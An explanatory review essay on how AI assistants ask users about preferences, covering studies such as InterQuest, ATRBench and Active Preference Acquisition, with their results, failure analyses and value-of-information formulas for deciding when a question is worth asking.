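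Scope uncertainty is when someone has a preference but it's unclear how widely it applies. For example, if someone has looked into the reputation of electronics sellers, InterQuest asks whether they also care about seller reputation when buying daily essentials. A yes extends the scope of the preference and a no keeps it at electronics, but neither changes its content. InterQuest explains its reasoning before each question and offers multiple-choice answers, with room to add details.

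Mei and colleagues report how one case ended but do not show an entry before and after a question, so the earlier steps here are a sketch based on how the system works. Suppose someone ticks battery life for both laptops and Bluetooth headphones in the opening survey. The model records "cares about battery life" with the scope "electronics", marks it unconfirmed, and gives the content a confidence of 0.9 and the scope 0.6. Then *p* is 0.54 and the entropy is almost 1 bit, so the attribute is a strong candidate for a question. InterQuest asks whether battery life matters in all electronics or only in those used unplugged, and the person chooses the second option.

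In the actual case, the revised scope was "non-plug-in electronics". When the participant later looked for a mains-powered projector, InterQuest left battery life out of the results, while a comparison system included it. A shop's "electronics" category would not have separated plug-in devices from the rest.

### Eighteen people and three systems

The evaluation had 18 participants aged 20 to 55, with an average age of 26. Each was assigned to products, restaurants or tour groups, and used three systems in random order to search for the same six items. For every item, each system asked its question and then presented eight kinds of information, any of which the participant could reject.

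The first comparison system gave the search history to GPT-4o without inferring persistent attributes. The second had InterQuest's two-level profile. Both chose what to ask about at random from the interests that suited the current item and were most frequent in related searches. Comparing InterQuest with the second system therefore isolates the effect of choosing questions by uncertainty.

Participants rejected an average of 1.16 of the eight kinds of information with the first system, 0.74 with the second and 0.46 with InterQuest. They also rated InterQuest's results as more relevant and insightful, and felt more confident making decisions based on them. Still, the improvement over the second system was about one fewer unwanted kind of information every three or four searches, and people took about as long to decide with either system.

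The difference in the profiles was much larger. Participants read the attributes that the two profile-building systems had inferred about them, and judged 87.5% of InterQuest's correct, compared with 57.6% of the other system's. The errors were as follows:

| Error | Profile with rule-based questions | InterQuest |
|---|---|---|
| Scope too narrow | 26 | 6 |
| Scope too broad | 15 | 8 |
| Not a long-term preference | 13 | 3 |
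| Scope completely wrong | 5 | 0 |
| Content inaccurately worded | 2 | 1 |

These counts and percentages work out to about 144 attributes per system, or eight per person. InterQuest reduced the number of scopes that were too narrow by about three quarters but the number that were too broad by only about half, and excessive breadth became its most common error. For example, one participant cared about shopping arrangements on overseas tours, but the profile extended this to all tours.

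Such an error can affect many later answers. In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) extracted preferences from real conversations, then made open-ended requests in the same category but a different situation. With five memory methods, the models' answers were less varied, with entropy on average 34.7% lower than when the models received the full history. Some of that narrowing may suit the person, but it also hides options from someone whose preference never applied to the new situation.

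Mei and colleagues also had experts examine searches in which InterQuest's results scored at least two points higher than a comparison system's. For the second system, the experts attributed 11 cases to a question that had confirmed a relevant attribute, four to a question that had ruled one out, and six to better earlier data or chance. They looked only at searches in which InterQuest scored higher, so this does not show how often a question made InterQuest's results worse.

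### What people said about the interruptions

The reported percentages are consistent with 108 questions, one for each search. Just over half of the questions were about scope, a sixth were about content, and about a quarter covered both. Answering them took 9.6% of participants' time. Sixteen of the 18 participants found the frequency acceptable, and six would have liked more questions. Three preferred to give more information at the start, and two wanted the questions to become less frequent as the system learned more about them.

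On seven-point scales, participants rated InterQuest's questions more natural than the rule-based ones (5.17 against 3.61) and more transparent (5.56 against 3.44). But they were no more willing to answer InterQuest's questions (5.72 against 5.78). Some felt that the rule-based questions helped more with the current search, because a question about restaurants in general does little to help someone choose one for tonight.

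When participants were asked what might stop them from answering, 14 mentioned complicated or time-consuming questions, 13 mentioned being in a hurry or similar circumstances, and 12 mentioned privacy. People who have set aside time for a paid experiment are seldom in a hurry, so the acceptance rate is probably higher than it would be in daily use. The quality of the questions matters too. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (2023) found that good clarifying questions improved searchers' performance and satisfaction, but poor and even middling ones did harm.

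### When agreeing is easy

InterQuest reminded one participant that they cared about hygiene in buffet restaurants and disinfection in Cantonese ones, then asked, "Do you consider the hygiene of all types of restaurants?" Few people would want to say no. A yes may mean that the person checks hygiene ratings everywhere, or only that they see themselves as someone who cares about hygiene.

People tend to agree with statements regardless of what they believe, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, summarises the evidence for this tendency and repeats the standard advice to avoid yes-or-no questions. InterQuest's multiple-choice format helps only if the options describe real alternatives.

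People may be especially ready to accept generalisations about themselves. Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, gave 238 people made-up predictions about their investing, some attributed to AI. People generally found the predictions convincing, and they rated flattering ones 1.19 points more valid than unflattering ones on a seven-point scale.

People may even accept a preference they have just contradicted. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then, in 200 trials, showed them the rejected one as their choice. They failed to notice in 91% of the trials, and some justified the swapped choice in detail. They had little stake in those responses, and would probably notice more quickly if an assistant got their own shopping preferences wrong. But a reminder such as "You mentioned caring about..."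 is still risky if the model has misread the earlier search, because the user may accept the mistake.

The InterQuest study also contains evidence against the objection. Participants rejected about 61 of the second system's 144 attributes, so they did not simply agree with whatever the profile contained. The 87.5% for InterQuest is harder to interpret, because participants had answered questions about some of those attributes earlier in the experiment and may have wanted to be consistent. The slower fall in over-broad scopes fits the idea that people agree too readily to extensions, but the counts are small and other explanations are possible.

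Mei and colleagues do not discuss agreement bias, the tendency to say yes regardless of what is asked. They chose closed questions because 13 of the 18 people in the preliminary study found them more effective, and they show the system's reasoning so that people can judge it. Seeing the reasoning may also persuade people to say yes. One participant suggested asking about conflicts between preferences instead, such as whether scenery or food matters more on a trip. People can't answer that kind of question just by agreeing, so it would better test what they care about.

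### Across tasks and across months

Finding the same attribute across six searches suggests that an interest is somewhat broad, but not that it will last. InterQuest dates each search, but neither of its confidence scores accounts for the time between searches. Someone furnishing a first flat might look up the material of pillows, curtains and chairs in one week, and the system would count this as consistent evidence of an interest in materials. It could just as well be a short-term intent that ends when the flat is furnished.

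Participants said a few attributes were not long-term preferences, which suggests that asking about duration can help. But their judgments were predictions, and nobody checked them months later. Mei and colleagues mention long-term use only when they suggest adjusting how often the system asks questions, to avoid tiring people. A follow-up could compare each confirmed attribute with the same person's searches three months later, including searches in which the system had not mentioned that attribute.

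The study also does not show whether an agent would ask such questions without a program that tells it to. InterQuest needs a search before it can start, and *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) points out that it does not serve people who are scrolling through a feed and have not yet formed a query.

Later systems treat unclear scope differently. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to infer scope from the history instead of asking, and to record whether each preference is still active. Compared with plain notes, adding fields for evidence, scope and status raised accuracy on personalised questions by only 1.3 percentage points with one assistant and 1.9 with another. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turns people's corrections of coding assistants into lasting rules, but does not store instructions meant for one task and keeps a rule inactive while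 its scope is unresolved. InterQuest, by contrast, uses an unconfirmed attribute once both confidence scores pass 0.5. If the attribute is wrong, a search table usually gains a row the person can ignore, but an assistant that made bookings on the same basis could buy the wrong ticket.

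## Whether agents ask about later needs without being told to: ATRBench

InterQuest's designers programmed it to ask about scope, but an ordinary assistant has to decide for itself whether to ask, and its current task seldom gives it a reason to ask about anything else. *Ask Now, Use Later* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant working for a person who avoids crowded or loud events. The assistant handles the person's early requests without trouble, but later accepts an invitation to a crowded event while the person is offline. A better memory would not have helped, because the person had never mentioned the preference. The assistant needed to ask during an earlier, related task, even though the answer would not have affected that task.

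Wu and colleagues call this problem Ask-to-Remember, or ATR. The assistant must decide whether to ask now for a preference that only a later task will need. The value-of-information formula gives such a question zero value when applied to one task at a time. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by valuing a question according to how often the answer will be reused. The assistant also has little to guide its choice of question, since many facts about a person might matter later and most never will.

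This also makes the skill hard to measure. Nobody can tell from a real conversation log which question the assistant should have asked, or how much an unasked question would have helped. So for their benchmark, ATRBench, Wu and colleagues wrote each person's preferences in advance, hid them from the assistant, and attached a later task to each one.

### Invented people with unspoken rules

The benchmark has 20 personas, drawn from a collection of synthetic American profiles. For each persona, GPT-5.4 proposed about two dozen "standing rules", which are lasting preferences that settle a particular later choice. Every rule had to go against what a helpful but uninformed agent would do. For example, a rule to delete promotional emails outright qualifies, but a rule to archive them would not, because agents tend to be cautious and archive them anyway.

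For each rule that passed, GPT-5.4 wrote a test task with tempting wrong options, such as a cheaper or better-rated choice than the one the rule favours. A simulated agent attempted the task three times with the rule and three times without it. The researchers kept the task only if at least two of the informed attempts succeeded and at most one of the uninformed attempts did. This left 284 rules, 11 to 19 per persona, each with one test session.

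The agent goes through 568 learning sessions before the tests, two for every rule. These are everyday jobs, such as booking a restaurant or answering a message, and the agent has 74 software tools for doing them. The model that wrote these jobs did not see the rules, but 72% of the rules concern a kind of action that comes up in at least one of the same person's learning sessions. The agent therefore often has a natural occasion to ask.

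GPT-5.4 also plays the person in these sessions, without knowing the rules. Whenever the agent sends a message, one model checks whether it asks about a standing preference, and another looks for a hidden rule that would answer it. If one matches, the person's reply includes a prepared answer. If not, the reply is "no strong preference there - your call". In one published exchange, an agent that had just sent a message asked whether it should always draft such messages for review first. The question matched a rule about sensitive messages, so the person said yes.

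The agent keeps the transcript of every learning session, so it cannot lose an answer through poor note-taking. The person then goes offline, and a program checks the agent's first relevant action in each test. In one test, the agent accepted an invitation that clashed with another event, although the rule called for a tentative reply. It later tried to reschedule, but the acceptance had already failed the test. Judging the first action is strict but reasonable, since an absent person cannot stop an acceptance from going out.

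### Four conditions and eight agents

In all the learning sessions, the instructions described the agent as the person's long-term assistant and told it to ask for anything the current task required. The four conditions differed in what came on top of that:

- By default, the agent received no further instructions.
- With permission, it read a definition of a standing rule and learned that it might ask about one, weighing the person's patience against future errors.
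- When forced, it read the same definition and had to ask exactly one such question per session, once the task was largely finished.
- The oracle skipped the learning sessions and received the answer it needed for each test.

The eight agents ran on models that were available by May 2026, all of which have newer successors or rivals. The figures are percentages of test tasks in which the agent acted correctly, averaged over the personas:

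| Model | Default | Permission | Forced | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 24.9 | 88.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.2 | 28.7 | 32.1 | 92.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 15.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 20.1 | 32.0 | 26.5 | 96.7 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 20.3 | 19.4 | 25.3 | 93.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 20.4 | 21.3 | 18.2 | 82.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.0 | 21.2 | 23.9 | 89.5 |
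| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 23.7 | 23.2 | 26.5 | 93.0 |

The oracle scores show that agents can usually act on a preference once they know it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best result from asking, with its score rising from 20.1% by default to 32.0% when it had permission to ask. That closed 15.5% of the gap between its default and oracle scores (11.9 of 76.6 points). MiniMax M2.7 closed 1.3% of its gap at best.

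Wu and colleagues ran each combination once, then repeated all four conditions three times with two of the models. The gap between default and oracle never fell below 62.7 points. Scores within a condition had standard deviations of up to 2.8 points, so small differences, such as GPT-5.4's drop from 15.0% to 13.3% with permission, mean little.

### Where the agents went wrong

A low test score could mean that the agent did not ask, that it asked about the wrong things, or that it learned the right things and did not use them. Wu and colleagues measured each of these separately. Three of the models show the pattern:

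| Model and condition | Questions per session | Questions that matched a rule | Rules learned | Learned rules applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, permission | 0.01 | too few to judge | 0.4% | too few to judge |
| GPT-5.4, forced | 1.00 | 9.4% | 12.7% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, permission | 0.14 | 22.4% | 7.1% | 97.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, forced | 1.01 | 8.9% | 15.6% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, permission | 0.80 | 10.1% | 13.3% | 88.9% |
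| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, forced | 1.00 | 6.0% | 11.3% | 87.2% |

With permission, six of the eight models asked at most 0.14 questions per session, and GPT-5.4 asked roughly one per hundred sessions. Only the two Gemini models asked often. Without permission, the agents asked almost no questions. The checking model counted 4,838 questions about standing preferences across all the learning sessions, and the rates for the permission and forced conditions account for roughly that many.

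Requiring the agents to ask questions got all of them to do so except MiniMax M2.7, which mostly ignored the instruction. But for the seven models that complied, only 6.0% to 10.4% of questions matched a hidden rule. A typical persona has about 14 rules and 28 learning sessions, so an agent whose every question matched a new rule could have learned them all in half the sessions. Claude Opus 4.7 learned the most when required to ask, but only about two rules per persona. A much larger share of its questions matched a rule when it decided for itself when to ask, though it then asked only about four questions per persona.

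Failure to apply the answers explains little of the gap. If GPT-5.4 had applied every rule it learned in the forced condition, its score would have risen by about two points, but the oracle was 64 points ahead. Agents applied a smaller share of what they learned when forced to ask, but Wu and colleagues treat this only as an observation because it rests on single runs and few learned rules.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, 2026) also found that how often agents ask is separate from how well they ask. Across eight models doing customer-service tasks, agents limited to one to three questions earned 86% to 94% of the reward they earned with unlimited questions. For the same demand on the user's attention, the most efficient models gained more than twice as much from their questions as the others did.

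### What counts as a miss

The match rates can understate the share of sensible questions, because a persona in ATRBench has preferences about roughly 14 matters and none about anything else. A real traveller asked about aisle seats or a hotel budget would often have an answer that the assistant could use for years. The researchers also chose surprising rules, so an agent that began by asking about common preferences, as a good human assistant might, would miss most of them. The oracle received the answers without asking, so its results do not show how much better an agent could have done, or how many of the 14 rules a skilled human would uncover with 28 questions.

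Some questions were also counted as misses by mistake. In a hand check, 90 of 100 recorded matches were right, and 4 of 100 recorded misses should have been matches. That small error rate matters because there were 4,359 recorded misses and only 479 recorded matches. If the sample is representative, about 170 questions should have been answered but weren't, which is more than a quarter of all the questions that truly matched a rule. Correcting for both kinds of error would raise the overall match rate from about 10% to 12% or 13%, which is still low.

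The default scores are low partly because the researchers discarded test tasks that an uninformed agent got right, so the scores do not show how often an uninformed assistant would go wrong in ordinary use. GPT-5.4, which wrote the tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which screened them, have the lowest default scores, at 15.0% and 15.6%. All the other models scored at least 20%. This may be chance, but tasks tuned to those two models' habits would be expected to produce the same pattern.

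One of the researchers also checked 100 of the rules by hand. Eight rules did not narrow the choice to one correct action, and for three others an uninformed agent would have acted correctly anyway. No learning session stated a preference outright, but in 19 cases an agent might have inferred the rule without asking, because the sessions contained at least two choices consistent with it. Wu and colleagues point out that these flaws tend to shrink the measured gap, because they either help the uninformed agent or hinder the oracle.

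The paper lists more basic limitations. Language models generated the rules and tasks from synthetic profiles, and a single model with a fixed way of answering played every person. These simulated people never volunteered a preference or changed their minds. Each rule is stable and has one correct action, whereas real preferences can depend on context, conflict with one another, or change. The 284 test tasks are only a proxy for what a person might later need, and scores depend on the mix of tasks.

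ATRBench does not test whether agents can tell lasting preferences from brief ones. Every prepared answer states a standing preference, so the agent can safely treat it as lasting. A real person asked about crowded events the week after a miserable concert might say "never again" and then buy festival tickets in the spring. An agent that did well on ATRBench by asking good questions could still store that answer as a permanent rule.

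ATRBench also doesn't penalize an agent for asking 28 questions, and real people may react to questions in ways the simulation leaves out. In *Is That Clear? (2026)*, participants who received clarifying questions felt better understood and made fewer follow-up requests to adjust the response to their preferences. But they also spent less time checking the responses and were more likely to accept ones with errors unchanged. If questions about later needs have the same effect, people may check an assistant's work less just as it begins to act for them in their absence. Wu and colleagues themselves warn that a system trained to ask more could become intrusive or keep preferences for longer than people expect.

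### Newer models and present needs

Tests of newer models from October 2026 cover an easier problem, where the current task needs the missing information. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 130 incomplete requests on a simulated iPhone and a record of 3,051 things its fictional owner had done. If the owner asks for a table at "my usual restaurant" tomorrow, the record shows which restaurant, but only the owner can supply the time and the number of guests.

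The tasks contained an average of 0.89 details that only the owner could supply. The models asked between 0.08 and 0.35 times per task, and even the best, Claude Opus 5, obtained 44% of those details. One model often considered asking in its written reasoning but then settled on a guess. When the models did ask, 60% to 77% of their questions obtained a detail they needed. This is far above the match rates in ATRBench, probably because an incomplete request hints at what is missing.

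For the same reason, making agents ask works better here. Ning and colleagues added a step that required the agent to look for missing details and ask about them before starting. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of necessary details obtained rose from 26% to 85%, and the share of tasks completed correctly rose from 39% to 54%. But the share of the agent's requests that obtained a needed detail fell from 60% to 43%.

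Even this benefit does not appear everywhere. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), simulated users gave nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, web tasks phrased in the users' own words. The agents asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, and only 24% of the questions were about a requirement the user had left out. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask before acting did not raise its average task completion on these reworded requests, which went from 0.434 to 0.421.

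The *iPrefBench* results also suggest that assistants may ask less as they learn more about someone. Models shown more of the owner's record asked fewer unnecessary questions, but they did not get better at noticing what the record lacked. Qwen3.8-27B obtained 34% of the details that only the owner could supply when it had only part of the record, and 21% when it had all of it. An assistant with months of notes may therefore be less likely to ask about crowded events, even if none of the notes mention them.

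## Choosing questions by how often the answer will be reused

An assistant could decide whether to ask someone about crowded events by weighing the value of information for the current task alone against the cost of asking. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned this into a procedure for language models. For each question *q* that it could ask, the agent calculates

NetVoI(*q*) = V_post(*b*, *q*) − V(*b*) − *c*

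Here *b* is the agent's current belief about what the person wants, V(*b*) is the expected benefit of acting before the answer, V_post is the expected benefit of acting after it, and *c* is the penalty for asking. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, updates its belief and repeats the calculation. When no question has a positive net value, it acts.

The language model estimates how likely each possibility is, predicts how a person would answer if each were true, and then re-estimates the probabilities assuming each answer in turn. The agent asks only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions to keep the number of possible answers small.

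Dong and colleagues tested the procedure in four domains with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first, the agent guessed which of 100 animals someone had in mind and earned 1 point for a correct guess. In the second, it chose among 15 medical diagnoses, starting from real conversations between doctors and patients, and earned 10 points for a correct diagnosis. In the third, it saw five of a person's past flight choices and predicted which of three new flights they would prefer. In the fourth, it shopped on a simulated website, following requests from which the researchers had removed details such as size and colour.

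Two of the published conversations show how the stakes affect the number of questions. In both, each question reduced the score by 0.05 points. In the animal game, the agent stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca, although it was only 55% confident. In the medical case, it was 90% confident of irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions but kept going, and by the thirteenth it had changed its diagnosis to constipation. An agent that always stopped at 90% confidence would have asked 17 questions in the animal game and given the wrong diagnosis in the medical case.

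The procedure matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model was confident enough. The largest lead was 1.36 points on a combined score out of 20 for the two guessing games, but another table in the paper implies a lead of only 0.26 for the same model, games and cost. The procedure lost at the two highest costs. When each question cost 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. With accurate estimates, the procedure should do at least as well on average as an agent that never asks, so it probably overestimated the value of its questions.

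In the flight task, GPT-4.1 earned as much reward when it asked an average of 1.5 questions as when it always asked four. But when a person tells the agent that they avoid early departures, the formula counts the value of that answer only for the first booking, even though the agent can probably use it for the next ten.

### Counting the later uses

Wang and colleagues, in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, count the others too. They call their approach Active Preference Acquisition, or APA. The value of learning a missing preference *m* is

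PPV(*m*) = E[sum over later tasks *k* of ΔU(*k*; *m*)] − C(*m*)

PPV stands for prospective personalization value, and ΔU(*k*; *m*) is how much better the assistant would do on task *k* if it knew *m*. C(*m*) is the burden on the person, which combines the effort of answering with the risk of disclosing personal information. They bear this burden once, but the gain can recur for as long as they use the assistant.

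In their example, asking about a preference carries a penalty of 0.15, and knowing it improves each task that uses it by 0.05. Suppose the preference is for an airline seat. An assistant that counts only the current task calculates a net loss of 0.10 on every flight, so it never asks. But over four flights the answer adds 0.20, for a net gain of 0.05. When every use brings the same gain, the break-even number of uses is the penalty divided by the gain per use, here 0.15 / 0.05 = 3.

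An assistant that counts later uses of an answer can still wait to ask until the answer is first needed. For example, it can ask about seats at the first flight booking, as long as it includes the other flights in its calculation. Waiting fails if the person is unavailable when the need arises, as in the tests by Wu and colleagues.

Almost twenty years earlier, Kapoor and Horvitz applied a similar formula in *Principles of Lifelong Learning for Predictive User Modeling* to BusyBody, a Microsoft program that learned when a computer user was too busy for message alerts. It occasionally used a pop-up to ask whether the person was busy. The program estimated how much one more answer would improve its handling of each alert, multiplied this by the number of future alerts, and subtracted a penalty for showing the pop-up.

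In simulations using two weeks of data from two employees, this version needed only six pop-ups for one and three for the other. A version that asked at random about half the time used 169 and 36, and its predictions were less accurate. The sample is very small, but the formula itself implies that the more future alerts the program counts, the more it asks at the start. Whoever sets that number is therefore also deciding how much to bother the person in the first weeks.

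### From missing attributes to a question

APA decides what to ask in four steps:

1. It finds what is missing. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, receives a catalogue of attributes, such as seat preference and hotel budget, along with what the assistant already knows. It picks up to ten unknown attributes that look reusable and drafts a question about each.
2. It forecasts the person's tasks. The model gives a weight to each of 16 task types, from flights to recurring meetings. A program converts the weights into the number of tasks of each type to expect.
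3. It computes each attribute's effect on choices. The program has three sample tasks of each type. In each one it picks the best option without the answer, then picks again for every answer the person might give, and averages the improvement.
4. It asks, defers or skips. The program subtracts the costs and asks the question with the best net value for its cost. It then recalculates, and continues until no question is worth asking or it has used up the budget for that interaction. It defers the remaining candidates to the next task and skips any that the person has refused to answer.

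The estimated benefit of an attribute is therefore

V(*m*) = sum over task types *f* of n(*f*) × R(*m*, *f*) × I(*m*, *f*)

where n is the expected number of tasks of that type, R is the share of sample tasks in which the attribute plays a part, and I is the average improvement in those tasks. As an invented example, suppose the forecast is six flights, seats matter in two of the three sample flights, and knowing the preference improves those by 0.05. The benefit is 6 × 2/3 × 0.05 = 0.20, which is enough to justify a cost of 0.15.

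The third step replaces the language model's ranking of what matters with a calculation, which made a large difference. When Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B rank the unknown facts by how much they were worth knowing, and held it to APA's budget, the results were worse than when it asked nothing. Without that limit, the model learned all the decoy facts the researchers had planted, such as a favourite colour, which affected no task.

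### Results for 180 simulated users

The test used the ActiveWebPref benchmark, with 180 simulated users. Each user had 27 attributes, about half of them hidden at the start, and ten tasks in the main test. The assistant scored 0 on a task if its choice broke a firm constraint. Otherwise it scored up to 1, depending mostly on how well the choice fitted the user's preferences. Net utility is the total score minus penalties for asking and disclosure.

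| Policy | Questions per user | Questions with no benefit | Task score | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | – | 6.289 | 6.289 |
| Ask everything | 13.5 | 73% | 7.263 | 4.918 |
| Best current-task rule | 2.0 | 31% | 6.853 | 6.664 |
| APA | 3.7 | 39% | 7.109 | 6.755 |
| Oracle | 2.1 | 3% | 7.265 | 7.058 |

APA asked 28% of the questions and achieved 84% of the improvement in task score that came from asking all of them. Its lead over the current-task rule was much smaller, at 0.091, and the p-value after correction for multiple comparisons was 0.0615, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. APA also had one extra chance to ask, before the first task, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of counting later uses.

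As expected, APA's lead grew with the number of tasks. APA was 0.011 behind with one task and 0.175 ahead with 20. Neither difference was significant by itself after correction, but the increase from one to the other was.

The methods differed most clearly in which preferences they learned. Over 20 tasks, the users had 576 missing preferences that were worth asking about and fitted within the budget. Of these, 198 (34.4%) were worth asking about only because the answers would be reused. APA learned 80.3% of the 198, and the current-task rule learned 5.1%.

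The current-task rule can still acquire some preferences that pay off only through reuse, because one answer can raise the value of another. In one case, a cuisine preference was worth at most 0.070 on any single task, slightly less than the 0.075 penalty for asking about it. Once the assistant knew how far the person would travel to a restaurant, the cuisine preference was worth 0.095, so the assistant asked. Among the 120 users with at least one preference that paid off only through reuse, APA's net utility was 0.263 higher than the current-task rule's, a significant difference.

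It is less clear that the benefit came from predicting reuse. When Wang and colleagues replaced the forecast with equal weights for all task types, net utility was essentially the same, at 6.760. They also tested a simpler method that asked the question that would most improve choices in any single task type, however rare. Limited to APA's question budget, this method reached 6.683, slightly above the current-task rule. Even among 60 users selected for having many preferences that were worth learning only if reused, APA's lead over this method was not significant.

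Wang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's tasks may be so regular that equal weights are good enough, or that Qwen3-8B may be too weak to forecast well. A person who flies every week and never books a restaurant would test the forecast better than someone who does a little of everything. The users were also simulated and gave exact answers that never changed.

### Why the oracle asks less

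The oracle in this study knew the hidden answers and the actual future tasks. It had the highest net utility even though it acquired only 44.9% of the preferences that reuse made worth asking about. This is possible because the researchers classified a preference as worth asking about by its average gain over the answers a person might give, while the oracle knew which answer each person would give.

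Suppose an assistant books aisle seats unless it knows the user wants a window. Half of its users want the aisle, so asking them changes nothing. The other half want a window, and knowing this improves each of their bookings by 0.10. The average gain is 0.05 per booking, and over four bookings the question is worth 0.15 to ask. The oracle would ask only the users who want a window. A real assistant cannot do that, because it would need to know the answer before asking.

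The gap between 80.3% and 44.9% therefore does not by itself show that APA asks too much. But the larger set of preferences APA acquired added only 0.307 to the average user's task score, while the oracle's smaller set added 0.369. APA's ranking of preferences also correlated only weakly (0.296) with their actual value. Wang and colleagues conclude that APA does acquire too many preferences, though they cannot say how much of the gap comes from poor estimates and how much from the oracle's unfair knowledge.

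The oracle never acquired any of these preferences before the first task that used them. It was set to wait whenever waiting had no downside, so this shows that asking earlier was unnecessary but does not show that it would have been harmful. An assistant that asks only when the subject comes up can therefore get most of the benefit of counting later uses.

Once a task has started, asking late can make the answer less useful. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents a missing piece of information at different points during long tasks. On one benchmark, when the goal was unclear, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded was 0.78 if the information arrived a tenth of the way through and 0.50 if it arrived at three tenths. By seven tenths, the chance was no better than the 0.40 the agents achieved without the information. A missing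 detail about which data to use still helped somewhat if it arrived before about halfway. This evidence suggests that the assistant can leave the seat question until the user first books a flight, but should ask it before comparing fares.

### What a question costs the person

APA takes its asking costs from a list that assigns each attribute a fixed value. When Wang and colleagues left the asking cost out of APA's decisions, it asked 1.79 times as many questions and its net utility fell by 0.257. But the list is part of the benchmark, and nobody checked it against how people feel about being asked.

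In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang tried to measure that burden. The cost of a conversation to the user's attention is

sum over questions of (1 + reading effort + avoidability)

A language model scores reading effort and avoidability from 0 to 1 each, so a question's total penalty is between 1 and 3 units. A question has low avoidability only if its answer is missing from the conversation, the agent cannot look it up, the task needs it, and the user can supply it. Asking shoppers for their size may meet these conditions, but asking for a price that is on the product page does not.

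Two professional annotators compared 60 pairs of conversations that had the same number of questions. When they saw a difference, their judgment of which conversation was more tiring matched this measure 75% of the time. Avoidability alone predicted their choice 74% of the time, while the number of words in the questions predicted it 57% of the time, not far above chance. Avoidable questions seem to bother people more than long ones. However, the annotators were reading other people's conversations and might feel differently about interruptions to their own work.

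Zhang's measure penalizes questions about later needs more heavily because the current task does not need the answers. Some InterQuest participants also preferred questions that helped with their current search. If asking about aisle seats during a hotel booking raised the penalty from 0.15 to 0.25, the break-even point would rise from three uses to five. That is another reason to wait for the first flight booking, when the person can see why the assistant is asking.

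Zhang also tested interruption budgets, which limit the number of questions per task. A limit of one question reduced the demand on the user's attention by 73%, and a limit of three reduced it by 36%. The agents kept most of their total reward, but they would have earned much of that without asking anything. Of the reward that questions added, they kept 49% with a limit of one and 80% with a limit of three.

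The questions that agents asked beyond a three-question limit added 1.8 reward points per unit of attention, on a 100-point scale, compared with an average of 3.5 when questions were unlimited. The limit is therefore better only for people who would give up more than about two points to save one unit of attention. No single limit suits everyone, but an assistant that serves one person for months could learn whether that person is better off with one.

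Softer methods worked less well. Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the demand on attention by only 16%. A filter adapted from Dong and colleagues did not reduce it at all, but it compared a question's information gain with a threshold rather than calculating the question's benefit to the task, so this result is weak evidence about the original rule.

Checking each proposed question against a word-for-word record of the user's earlier replies did help. Under the same limits, it cut the attention cost by a further 13% with little loss of reward. Without the record, the same check lowered reward at the same attention cost, because the agent had no way to identify questions the user had already answered.

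### Preferences that lapse

The APA calculation assumes that every preference will last until the final task. The language model labels each attribute as stable, semi-stable or ephemeral, and is instructed to favour reusable preferences over passing details. But the label doesn't affect the estimated value, so a semi-stable preference gets full credit for every expected use, just as a stable one does. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that acquired preferences may go stale, but their test could not show how much this matters, because the users' preferences stayed fixed and none of the missing ones were ephemeral.

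Suppose their example changes slightly, so that the seat preference has a 20% chance of lapsing before each use. These figures are illustrative and do not come from their paper. The chance that the preference still holds is 0.8 at the first flight, 0.64 at the second, 0.512 at the third and about 0.41 at the fourth. That gives 2.36 expected uses, with a total value of 2.36 × 0.05 = 0.118. This is less than the 0.15 penalty for asking, so the question is no longer worth asking.

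In general, if each use brings a gain *g* and the preference survives to the next use with probability *s*, then *n* uses are worth

*g* × (*s* + *s*² + … + *s*ⁿ)

With a gain of 0.05 per use, this gives:

| Number of uses | Never lapses | 10% chance before each use | 20% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.155 | 0.118 | 0.089 |
| 7 | 0.350 | 0.235 | 0.158 | 0.107 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.395 | 0.198 | 0.117 |

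If a preference has a 20% chance of lapsing, the answer must be used seven times before the question is worth asking. At 25% or more, the question is never worth asking, because the total cannot exceed 0.15 however many times the answer is used. Even an assistant that expects to serve someone for years therefore has little reason to ask about a preference that will probably be gone in a month, although under the APA formula the question's value would rise with every year added.

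Even this estimate may be too high, because it assumes that a lapsed preference does no harm. An assistant that keeps booking aisle seats for someone who now prefers the window makes those bookings worse. If each use after the lapse loses 0.05, the four flights are worth only 0.036 in total.

The chance that a preference will lapse is also not always constant. The guest travelling to a wedding in Vienna wants something only until a known date, so the assistant should count only the journeys before then. The woman who takes the night train to her parents every Christmas has a preference that lapses in January and returns in December. If the assistant deleted it each January, it would have to ask her again every year.

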